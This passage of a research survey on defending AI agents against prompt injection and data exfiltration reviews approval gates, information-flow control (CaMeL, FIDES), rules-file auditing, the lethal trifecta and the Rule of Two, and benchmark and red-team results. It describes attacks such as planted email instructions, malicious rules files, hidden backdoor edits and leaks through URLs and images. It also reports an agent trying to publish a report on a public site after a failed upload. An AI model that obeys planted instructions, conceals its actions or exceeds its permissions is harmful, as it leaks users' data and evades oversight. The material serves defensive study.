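which is a short fingerprint that changes if any detail of Δ changes. The user sees the proposed action on a phone and approves it with a passkey, which signs a message that includes h and a number used only once. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored Δ. If the agent sends the call again with different arguments, the digests don't match and the gateway refuses. Silverlock arrives at the same rule from another direction. The standard proof that protects a credential covers the web address of a request but not its body, so the host has to fix the complete request, authorize it, and run that same copy.

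With trusted rendering, the gateway also writes the text on the approval card, using Δ rather than the agent's description. The description appears only in a separate box marked as untrusted. The card's title lists every recipient, and the gateway makes hidden characters visible.

In one test case, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent adds a blind copy to an outsider. The agent's own description leaves out the copy but is otherwise true. The researchers showed this description and the gateway's card to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the request when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the card.

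Effect binding is far from standard in the software developers use to build agents. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten such products and could measure binding for eight approval mechanisms. Three passed and one passed in part. In the other four, after the user approved an action, other code could change what ran. Developers can close some of these gaps themselves, and the products change quickly. The audit did not cover Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor.

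In simulated attacks, approvals that didn't name the action never stopped an attacker from changing the arguments, reusing an approval or extending a permission to a new recipient. None of these attacks succeeded against ASU, but its design nearly guarantees this, because it binds each approval to a stored call and runs only that call.

Trusted rendering also had a large effect, but it depended on the approver. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, the researchers had the agent describe the user's task while requesting the attacker's action. The attack succeeded 54% of the time when a simulated approver saw only the agent's description and compared it with the task. The gateway's card cut that to 3%. Another simulated approver believed the agent's description whenever it was visible, so the card made no difference until the researchers removed the description. The rate then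 fell to 5%.

The 15 models caught 30% of a wider set of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the card. They refused none of the harmless requests when reading the description, but 16% when reading the card. Most of those refusals cited placeholder text in the test messages, and excluding those refusals would have lowered the rate to about 2%. A more detailed card gives the approver more to object to, and some objections will be wrong.

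No people took part in these experiments, so the results don't show how often a real user would notice an extra recipient. Using a separate phone had no measurable benefit over a trusted prompt on the agent's own machine, but none of the attacks tampered with that machine's display. When the agent sent many requests, a simulated person approved a harmful one 45% to 60% of the time, even with ASU's limits on the number of requests.

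ASU also lets a user approve similar calls in advance, with much tighter limits than ConLeash. A permission can let an amount vary up to a cap, or a text vary up to a certain length, but it must fix any recipient, account, path or web address. It applies to one tool in one session and expires. The purchasing assistant could send several messages to the packaging firm under one such permission, but it would have to ask again for each new file. ConLeash would let the assistant read the whole Suppliers folder, but ConLeash relies on a model to label each call correctly.

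Even a narrow permission makes the user's first decision matter more. In a simulated attack that redirected an approved action to a new recipient, the option to approve similar calls reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to zero for a fairly attentive approver. For a careless one, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one click also approved the later calls.

Effect binding covers only what the agent sends, not what comes back. For a mail search, the digest can guarantee that the host runs the exact query the user approved, but the emails the search returns aren't part of Δ.

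## Text that comes back from permitted reads

Even a mail search that the user approved word for word can return an email with a planted instruction. The instruction then stays in the conversation, and the model reads it again before every later call.

A gate can stop a harmful call that the returned text leads to, but the text has already reached the model. How much the gate protects depends on how often hostile text arrives, how easily it misleads the model, and how much harm it can do without triggering a call that the gate checks.

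### Multiplying the chances

For a planted instruction to cause harm through a tool call, hostile text has to arrive (H), the agent has to propose a harmful call because of it (C), and the gate has to allow that call (A). The chance of harm from one read is

P(harm) = P(H) × P(C | H) × P(A | H, C),

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose one mail search in 100 returns hostile text, the agent proposes a harmful call in 5% of those cases, and the gate allows 10% of those calls. These numbers are invented. Their product is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00005, or one search in 20,000. An office that runs 200 searches a day would expect a harmful call to go through about every 100 days.

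The formula holds only if each factor is conditional on the earlier ones. Multiplying the agent's error rate from one test by the gate's from another treats the two as independent, but they aren't, because the same attacker writes the text with both in mind. The agent is more likely to follow a planted note asking it to send the price list to "our new accounts address" than a crude command, and the resulting call also looks more like the reply the user wanted. If the gate allows half of such calls instead of 10%, the chance of harm rises to one search in 4,000.

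The factors can also rise together for other reasons. If an agent and an automated reviewer are built on similar models, the same wording may mislead both. Attackers have more reason to send hostile text to agents that tend to follow it, and sending another email takes almost no effort.

In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic hides tool results from the reviewer so that a planted instruction can't influence it directly. An attacker can still try to get the agent to make a call that looks ordinary to the reviewer.

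### Harms that need no gated call

Some harms involve only read calls, so they never reach the third factor. A line in a supplier's email could lead the assistant to leave a complaint out of the weekly summary. If the user asks which of three packaging firms to choose, text on one firm's website could bias the assistant's recommendation, and the user would then place the order personally.

Edits in a folder where the user has approved them in advance pose a similar problem. Auto mode lets Claude Code change files inside the current project without consulting the reviewer, on the grounds that the user can inspect the changes through version control, but that works only if somebody reads them.

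An agent may also hide what it has done. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which an attack generally counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, attackers had to get an assistant checking for urgent emails to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. In another, they had to get a coding agent to insert a backdoor when asked to fix a bug.

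The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action to aim for, so real attackers would usually have a harder time. But participants couldn't build up an attack over several turns, and most of the models ran with reasoning switched off. AI companies helped sponsor the competition, and some of their employees co-authored the paper.

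These rates are for the models without a consent gate. A gate might have held the backdoor edit for approval, but few users would want to be asked each time an assistant marks an email as read.

### Tool descriptions and rules files

The model also reads some inbound text before it makes any call, including the tool descriptions that outside MCP servers provide. A planted instruction in a description can influence the model even if the agent never uses the tool. Requiring approval for every call to the tool wouldn't prevent this, because the model has already read the description.

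Rules files carry a similar risk. Dhuri tested such a file as a way to control coding agents, but someone who can change the file can also use it to attack them. These files normally contain instructions, so a malicious instruction doesn't look out of place.

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen et al., 2026) presents a program of the same name for checking a rules file before relying on it. The program tests whether the file's instructions require more access than a task needs. In the paper's example, a developer wants an agent to rename a function, but the rules file includes an instruction to upload an archive to another machine first. A language model translates that instruction into permissions to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the other machine.

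Aletheia runs the agent in a sandbox with all three permissions, then once more for each permission with that one removed. The agent reads the same rules file every time and starts from a fresh copy of the project. Permission p is unnecessary if

Pass(Y) ∧ Pass(Y₋ₚ) ∧ A(C₋ₚ) ⊊ A(C).

Y is the code from the full run, and Y₋ₚ is the code from the run without p. Both must pass the same tests, which the researchers write independently of the rules file. The last condition requires the restricted sandbox, C₋ₚ, to allow strictly less access than the full one, C. Without it, Aletheia could remove permission to read a file while another permission still covered the whole folder, and the comparison would not show whether p was needed. A single unnecessary permission is enough to flag the rules file.

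Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rules files in the test and 3 of 85 harmless ones. A check took about 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average, and files that request more permissions need more runs. However, Shi and colleagues used one small task, renaming a function, and one model for every file. A rule about publishing software may legitimately need network access that a renaming task doesn't, so the false-positive rate could be quite different with other files and tasks. Aletheia would also have nothing to remove if a malicious rule needed no extra access, for example if it told the agent to weaken a password check in a file the agent was already editing.

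### Screening, restricting and tainting

During a session, a host can also screen inbound text for planted instructions, limit where the agent may read, or let the agent read freely and tighten the rules on later calls.

The probe in Claude Code's auto mode screens file contents, web pages, command output and replies from outside tools. False alarms do little harm because the probe only attaches a warning to go back to what the user asked for. For example, an agent summarizing a security bulletin can still read an attack quoted in it. But a real attack also reaches the model, and the outcome then depends on how well the model follows the warning. Anthropic has published error rates for auto mode's reviewer, but neither of its posts on auto mode gives one for the probe alone. A host could delete flagged text instead, but this would sometimes remove text the user needed.

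Restricting which sources an agent can read doesn't require anyone to recognize an attack. Google does this for its Gemini agent in Chrome by keeping two lists of origins (roughly, website addresses) for each session. Gemini can only read from origins on the first list, but it can read, click and type on those on the second. If a page embeds content from an origin on neither list, the browser doesn't show that content to the model. According to SecurityWeek, the function that chooses the origins is isolated from untrusted content, which should keep instructions on a hostile page from getting its origin added to a list.

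An agent limited to permitted sites can't follow a lead to a site that nobody expected it to need. A permitted site can also carry text by strangers. In several scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the attacker controlled a review, an advertisement or a comment on an otherwise legitimate page. The purchasing assistant has the same problem with its mailbox, which it must read to be useful. The office could limit it to known senders, but then it would miss inquiries from new suppliers, and a known supplier's account might be compromised.

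The third control, tainting, lets the agent read untrusted text but restricts what it can do afterward. Once the agent has read such text, the host marks the session as tainted and blocks or asks about calls it would otherwise have allowed. Model Context Protocol lists this as a possible use for a label such as seesUntrustedData, which would identify tools that expose the agent to text from outsiders. Tainting works whether or not anyone notices the attack, but it restricts harmless sessions as much as hostile ones. The purchasing assistant reads supplier emails at the start of nearly every task, so nearly every session would be tainted within a minute.

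In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tracked which data an ordinary agent handled was untrusted and blocked tool calls that broke their policies. They tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. With no attack under way, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack.

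### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The session becomes tainted because the model that chooses the calls also reads the untrusted text. In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed splitting these jobs between two models, and two designs from 2025 build on his idea.

The first, CaMeL, comes from Debenedetti and colleagues. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts information from it, but has no tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and makes the tool calls. It stores each extracted piece of information as a variable with a tag listing its permitted uses, and checks the tags before each call.

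For the purchasing assistant, the plan might be to find the packaging firm's latest email, extract the order number, look up the delivery date and reply to the firm's address. A planted instruction could make the quarantined model return the wrong order number, but it couldn't add a step that mails out the price list. If the plan took the reply address from the email, the attacker could change that address. In that case, the tags let the interpreter block private data from going to an address that came from a stranger. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarizes the AgentDojo results as nearly all attacks stopped and a comparable share of tasks completed.

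CaMeL's weakness is that the plan can't depend on what the results contain. A request such as "do whatever the supplier's email asks, if it seems reasonable" can't be planned until someone has read the email.

FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, gives the agent more choice. Every piece of data has a label for trust and a label for secrecy. The trust label is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted:

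T ⊔ U = U.

The secrecy label lists who may read the data. If a clerk and a manager may read one file, and the manager and a lawyer may read another, only the manager may read a summary of both. Before each call, FIDES checks these labels against the policy for that tool. Under the basic policies, a call with serious consequences is allowed only if its context contains no untrusted text. A call that sends data out is allowed if it meets that condition or if every recipient may read the data.

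FIDES hides untrusted results in variables, much as CaMeL does, and can pass them to a quarantined model. But the main model may also open a variable and read the text, which taints the session from then on. There is a middle way for simple questions. The main model can have the quarantined one answer only yes or no, for example on whether an email asks for a meeting, and a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an attack. (Costa and colleagues left this restriction out of their benchmark tests because few of the tasks needed it.)

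The table gives the share of tasks completed, in percent, when nobody was attacking. All three agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Kind of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovers some of the performance lost to the checks, except on the travel tasks, where the policies already allowed most calls and GPT-4o struggled to use the variables. Replacing GPT-4o with o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's score on those tasks from 41% to 68%.

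The attacks succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent without checks, 21 times against FIDES without checks, and never against any design with checks. The last result depends on correct labels, which the researchers ensured by marking as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark used. A real office would have to work out which fields strangers can write to. The researchers also excluded attacks that only changed the text an agent passed on. They note that instructions in an email could still make the quarantined model return an empty summary, so FIDES doesn't prevent every harm that can occur without a gated call. FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy.

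Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of the company's kit for building agents. In its example, an agent reads a public bug report containing a planted instruction, follows it, and opens a file of secrets. The host allows the read but blocks the attempt to post the contents publicly, and can ask a person to decide. But if a developer forgets to label a tool, the kit treats its output as trusted and public. MCP's openWorldHint has the opposite default, which assumes contact with outsiders unless the tool's author declares otherwise. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should adopt a stricter default.

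### Counting approvals as a cost

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests like these make label tracking look worse than it is. The tests compare an agent that must finish without human help against an unprotected agent that runs every call without asking, but in a real product the unprotected agent would keep stopping for approval. The researchers therefore count the approvals an agent needs for the tasks it completes. By that measure, basic label tracking cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 on AgentDojo without reducing the share of tasks completed.

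They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the agent knows the policies and can take them into account when planning. Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which relabels it as trusted. If a harmless email lists ten things to do, each requiring a consequential call, the user would get ten approval prompts without endorsement but decide only once with it. Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when neither could ask for help, and FIDES needed up to 1.9 times as many approvals overall.

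Kolluri and colleagues ran these tests without attacks and assumed the user would approve whatever the task required. Endorsement seems riskier under attack. If the email contains an eleventh, planted item, the user's single decision covers it too, and they can catch it only by reading the whole email. Separate prompts would at least show the planted call on its own.

Other researchers are extending CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so software can verify a plan before the plan runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the design to systems with several agents.

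### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Most coding agents rely on the model's own resistance to attacks, often with an added reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation that helps separate their effects. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex available on July 17. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as exfiltration or financial fraud.

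The last column below gives counts calculated from the published rates, assuming 720 runs per model in each mode and an average over the same three Claude models.

| Models | Mode | Attacks that succeeded | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 2,160 |
| Latest Claude models, average | Bypass mode | 0.09% | 2 of 2,160 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
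| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

Every run contained hostile text, so the first factor in the product was 1, and the bypass and full-access rows show roughly how often each model carried out a harmful action without a reviewer. In this test, the choice of model mattered far more than the gate. Without a reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was about 200 times the average for the Claude models. Even with its reviewer on, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 60 times as often as the Claude models did without one.

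The gate's contribution is easier to measure for Codex. If Codex's two modes differed only in the reviewer, Auto-review prevented about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Claude Code had only about two successful attacks to prevent. The drop from two to none could be chance, and auto mode includes the probe as well as the reviewer, so these figures can't show how well either one works.

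Auto mode's added layers made a clearer difference in a browser test of Opus 5, although Anthropic was testing its own product. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, from Anthropic's system card, that attacks across 129 scenarios succeeded at a rate of 3.7% without auto mode and 0% with it.

The comparison between companies has several weaknesses. Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results. That might have made the attacks especially effective against related Claude models, or less effective if Anthropic had since trained those models against similar attacks. Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test didn't include the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

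Zero successes in 720 runs is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If all the runs were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But each scenario was run ten times, and those runs are more like repeats of one test than separate tests. Treating the 72 scenarios as the sample raises the limit to about 4%, so up to one in 25 scenarios of this kind could defeat auto mode and the test could still have missed them all. Testing three models on the same scenarios doesn't increase the number of scenarios. The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble those tested, and attackers have a strong incentive to look for different ones.

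### Attackers who adapt

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that the reviewer is better than asking people to approve every step, but wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection result. He doubted that any version of auto mode could catch a malicious software package whose setup instructions look normal. Developers ask agents to follow such instructions all the time, so neither the text nor the resulting call would stand out.

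Less than three weeks later, the pseudonymous security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, which describes a targeted attack that started from a request to summarize a website and got the agent to run the attacker's code in 60% to 80% of attempts. The sample was small, and this was one attack by a skilled person, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often auto mode fails in general. It is compatible with the Trajectory Labs result, because those attacks were built against another model and this one was built against the product it hit. The targeted attack is probably the better guide for a company deciding what an agent may access, because an attacker needs only one method that works and can reuse it.

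OpenAI's results also show how much an injection's success depends on the attacker. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections by trying an attack, watching the response and trying again. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of a set of indirect injection scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, while human attackers succeeded in only a small share. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-Red's direct injections worked in 0.05% of attempts. Trajectory Labs recorded a 19.03% success rate against the same model.

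The results differ partly because direct injections arrive in the message to the model rather than in inbound text. But GPT-5.6 Sol also scored above 97% on several benchmarks of indirect injection, which still implies a much lower failure rate than Trajectory Labs found. A likelier explanation is that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red's attacks but not against the attacker Trajectory Labs used.

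Willison and wunderwuzzi conclude that developers should limit what an agent can reach. wunderwuzzi recommends running the agent in an isolated environment and monitoring it, whatever the reviewer's score. Willison wants to keep data and tools that could do harm out of the agent's reach, so that an attacker who takes control of it gains very little.

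## How private data leaves through permitted calls

An attacker who takes control of an agent can steal only what the agent can both read and send somewhere. The reveal tier covers both steps. Reading is easier to control because the secret enters the conversation at one definite moment.

### Secrets that enter the conversation

Suppose the purchasing assistant fetches the password for a supplier's ordering site. The password then stays in the conversation, and the model receives it again before every later call. Refusing a later call doesn't remove it. The host could delete the password from the conversation, but by then the model may have copied it into a file or a message. After the fetch, the gate can only check each later call for the password, in whatever form it appears. To be safe, the office would have to change the password. The gate therefore has to allow or refuse the fetch before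 the tool returns the password.

The secrets manager tsafe has a small gate of this kind around its reveal tool. The tool is available only if whoever starts the server sets a flag for that session, and the same person lists the keys the server may access. When the model calls the tool, it first records the attempt in an audit log, so the record survives even if the program then crashes. It then checks that the requested key is on the list, opens the store and returns the password as plain text.

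No step in that sequence requires a person to approve access to this particular password. On some machines, the operating system's keychain protects the store and may require a fingerprint, and tsafe treats access to the keychain as implicit consent. Comments in the code describe the fingerprint as an extra layer where available, not a requirement. A fingerprint shows only that the user unlocked the store, perhaps without realizing that the model was about to read a password. Someone makes the main decision when they set the flag, perhaps hours earlier, and that decision covers every key on the list. A host can add its own approval prompt for each call, but tsafe doesn't require one.

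HashiCorp's *Vault MCP server reference* lists a read_secret tool that returns the secret's value, so the model reads every secret it uses that way. By default, tsafe avoids this by running a command with the secret in its environment. But the command's output still goes back to the model, and programs sometimes print their settings, including passwords, when something goes wrong. A later release of tsafe, since withdrawn from its package registry, always redacts that output. None of that release's three tools returns a secret's value, and its status tool reports how many secrets there are without naming them.

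Hiding a password doesn't limit what the agent does with it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorized there. If the purchasing assistant can log in to the ordering site, ordinary tool results may reveal everything the password protects, even if the password itself stays secret.

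### Reads that also send

A web address can carry data out even though most schemes count fetching a page as a read. Websites commonly log the addresses people request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker can try to make a model request an address containing private data, such as a document title, and then read the data in the site's log. The page that comes back doesn't matter. A search query or any other parameter sent to an outside service can also carry data out.

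Hosts often respond with a list of trusted sites. OpenAI gives two reasons this isn't enough. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at a trusted address and end at an attacker's. A strict list also produces many warnings, which teaches people to click through them.

A site's name may not identify who receives the data, either. Willison's collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a January 2026 case involving Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. The agent could reach only a short list of domains, but the list included Anthropic's service for developers, and researchers got the agent to upload files to an attacker's account there. In a September 2025 case, Salesforce's list of trusted image sources still included an expired domain. The researchers who found it registered the domain and received customer data.

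OpenAI checks the exact address instead of the site. It keeps an index of public web addresses, gathered by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations. If an address is in the index, it is unlikely to contain a particular user's private data, and the agent can load it automatically. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. In another post, OpenAI calls this mechanism Safe Url and says it can show the user the information that would be sent. The check can also flag legitimate private links. For example, a page for tracking one of the purchasing office's orders would probably never appear in a public index, so opening it would trigger a warning.

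The fetch tool in Anthropic's chat product had a similar rule. It could open addresses that the user had typed or that a web search had returned, which prevented the model from making up an address containing private data. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. According to Willison, Ayush Paul used this in 2026 to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Paul's site had supplied all the addresses, so the rule didn't block them, and the agent revealed the private information through its choice of links. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

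### Links and images in a reply

A consent gate never checks the agent's reply to the user, because the reply isn't a tool call. However, the host may load content from the internet when it displays the reply. In *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Willison (2023) described how a planted instruction could make ChatGPT include an image from any server in its reply. When the application loaded the image, it sent the server an address that could contain private data. OpenAI's first fix was to check whether each image was safe before displaying it.

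Links can leak private data in their URLs without a click, because chat services such as Slack fetch the links in a message to show a title and preview (Willison, 2024, *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*). An application that posts an agent's messages to Slack can turn these previews off.

Even a message to the user's own inbox can leak private data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let its agent send such messages without approval. The messages could contain images from outside servers, and Willison reported in May 2026 that opening a message could pass data to an attacker, including links for downloading the user's files. A gate that checked only the recipient would not have prevented this, because the recipient was the user. The host has to treat loading an image or preview as an outgoing request and restrict it like any other.

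### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together allow an attacker to steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them, reading the private data and sending it out. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this kind of theft.

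The purchasing assistant has all three.

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | External communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read file | Yes | If an outsider wrote the file | No |
| Fetch web page | No | Yes | Yes, through the address |
| Send mail | No | No | Yes |
| Fetch stored password | Yes | No | No |

Mail search and web fetching together have all three capabilities, and both are in the read tier. No single tool here has all three, so reviewing tools one at a time would miss the problem. If the office required approval for every outgoing email but let reads pass freely, an attacker could still get data out in a web address that the agent fetches.

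Model Context Protocol treats risk as a property of the session because users routinely combine tools from several servers. Researchers have demonstrated the problem with a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. Willison notes that vendors usually fix such leaks by blocking the route by which data leaves, but they can't do that for combinations that users assemble themselves. A single server can also expose private data. GitHub's server could read both private code and public bug reports, which anyone can write, and it could publish proposed changes.

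A host could enforce a rule for the whole session, such as the Model Context Protocol example of blocking tools that reach external systems once the session has accessed private data. Under that rule, the purchasing assistant would be unable to fetch web pages or reply to the packaging firm after its first mail search.

Willison thinks external communication is generally the easiest of the three to remove. He welcomed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, which limits network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Planted instructions can still reach the model and make its answers wrong. Willison likes that the limits don't depend on another model's judgment, but he infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker.

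### The Rule of Two

Data theft isn't the only harm a planted instruction can cause. An attacker might want the purchasing assistant to cancel an order, which doesn't require any data to leave. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to cover such cases. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
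- it can change state or communicate externally

If a task needs all three and can't be split into separate sessions, the agent should work only with a person's approval or another reliable check.

Meta works through the rule for a hypothetical email assistant, and its options carry over to the purchasing office.

| What the office restricts | How it could do so | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders | It misses new suppliers |
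| Sensitive systems and private data | Run the assistant in a test environment | It can't do its job |
| Changes and communication | Allow only trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft | Some replies have to wait for a person |

Only the last option is practical for this office, and it mostly recreates the assistant's existing gate on outgoing mail. The rule does add a restriction on web fetching. For a travel assistant with the same combination of properties, Meta recommends opening only web addresses that come from trusted sources, not ones the agent has constructed.

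Meta also lets an agent change its restrictions partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before opening internal files. The purchasing assistant could look up a supplier's public prices this way and compare them with its own price list, but it couldn't email the result. Starting a new session for the email would help only if the new session didn't inherit untrusted text from the old one. A summary written by an agent that has read a hostile page may contain the attacker's instruction.

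Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, liked the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which marked any two properties as "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" includes any system that matters to the user's security. An agent without access to them can make only changes that do little damage, such as in a sandbox. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it means the rule can help only if the office correctly decides which systems matter.

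A session that follows the rule can still leak data without an attacker. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt, but removing every untrustworthy input wouldn't have prevented it. Meta says the rule doesn't cover an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it can fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

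Both rules also apply regardless of how well a model resists planted instructions. After the Trajectory Labs evaluation, in which no attack succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta". Meta's rule is meant to apply only until systems can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, so the dispute is partly about whether they can yet. In November 2025, Willison thought that was far off, citing *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks, most with success rates above 90%. Newer models do much better in tests, but wunderwuzzi's attack on auto mode still succeeded in most attempts, so the rules seem worth keeping for now.

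### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

When a session has all three properties for good reason, neither rule can distinguish a harmless message from a leak. To do that, the host has to check what the message contains and where the contents came from.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's restriction.

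Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as sending a file to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the call itself. To catch both, they built a monitor that records the agent's actual calls and their effects and never relies on the agent's account of them. It also tracks which data each file came from. If the agent writes a new file z′ after reading z₁ to zₖ, then

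L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ),

where L(z) is the set of sources that z descends from. The new file inherits every source of everything that went into it, whether or not the agent copied anything from that source. The rule errs in this direction so that a sensitive source never drops out of the record.

Knowing that the file came from the raw rows isn't enough to decide the invoice case, because genuine totals come from those rows too. The monitor therefore also checks how the agent derived the file. Its record shows that the agent selected rows, which doesn't fit a restriction to totals.

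Before a consequential call, the monitor first checks whether its record of the relevant history is complete. If it isn't, the monitor returns "unknown" rather than assuming the call is safe. If the record is complete, the monitor returns "violation" when the combined effect would break the user's policy and "allowed" otherwise.

This method suits files better than text the model writes itself. The purchasing assistant's reply to the packaging firm could draw on anything the assistant has read. Applied strictly, the lineage rule would treat the reply as derived from the whole conversation, so a ban on sending price data could block ordinary replies once the assistant had opened a price list.

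### Showing people the history

The monitor's record can also help a person decide whether to approve a call. Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that shows the user's original restriction word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. Above the buttons, it also shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the call would send it to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events that support this statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the user still has to judge whether it is one.

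Hossain and colleagues compared this screen with three others. The simplest had only a short description of the action, and the second added the exact arguments. The third also showed the restriction and a complete chronological log, so it contained the same facts as the Ledger without connecting them. Eighty unpaid volunteers recruited through social media took part, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the restriction.

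| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 points from the first screen to the third, and by another 8.3 points with the Ledger. The first two screens didn't show the restriction, but a real user would have written it and might remember it, so the study may overstate how badly simple prompts do.

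The advantage of the Ledger over the log is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the Ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points. The 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the data are compatible with no benefit. The researchers did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory. The evidence that the Ledger saves time is slightly stronger, with an estimated saving of about 5 seconds per decision and an interval from 0.1 to 11 seconds.

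The Ledger didn't help when a violation depended on several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how a file's contents passed through several other files, although 30 decisions are too few to be sure. A confidently worded but wrong sentence could also mislead users, and Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether users would notice the error.

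### Blocking without a person

Hossain and colleagues also used the monitor as an automatic gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. They tested it with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, each in 120 runs with an attack and 120 without.

| Agent | Gate | Attack runs with an unauthorized effect | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Off | 52 of 120 | 104 of 120 |
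| Llama | On | 6 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen | Off | 58 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Qwen | On | 7 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

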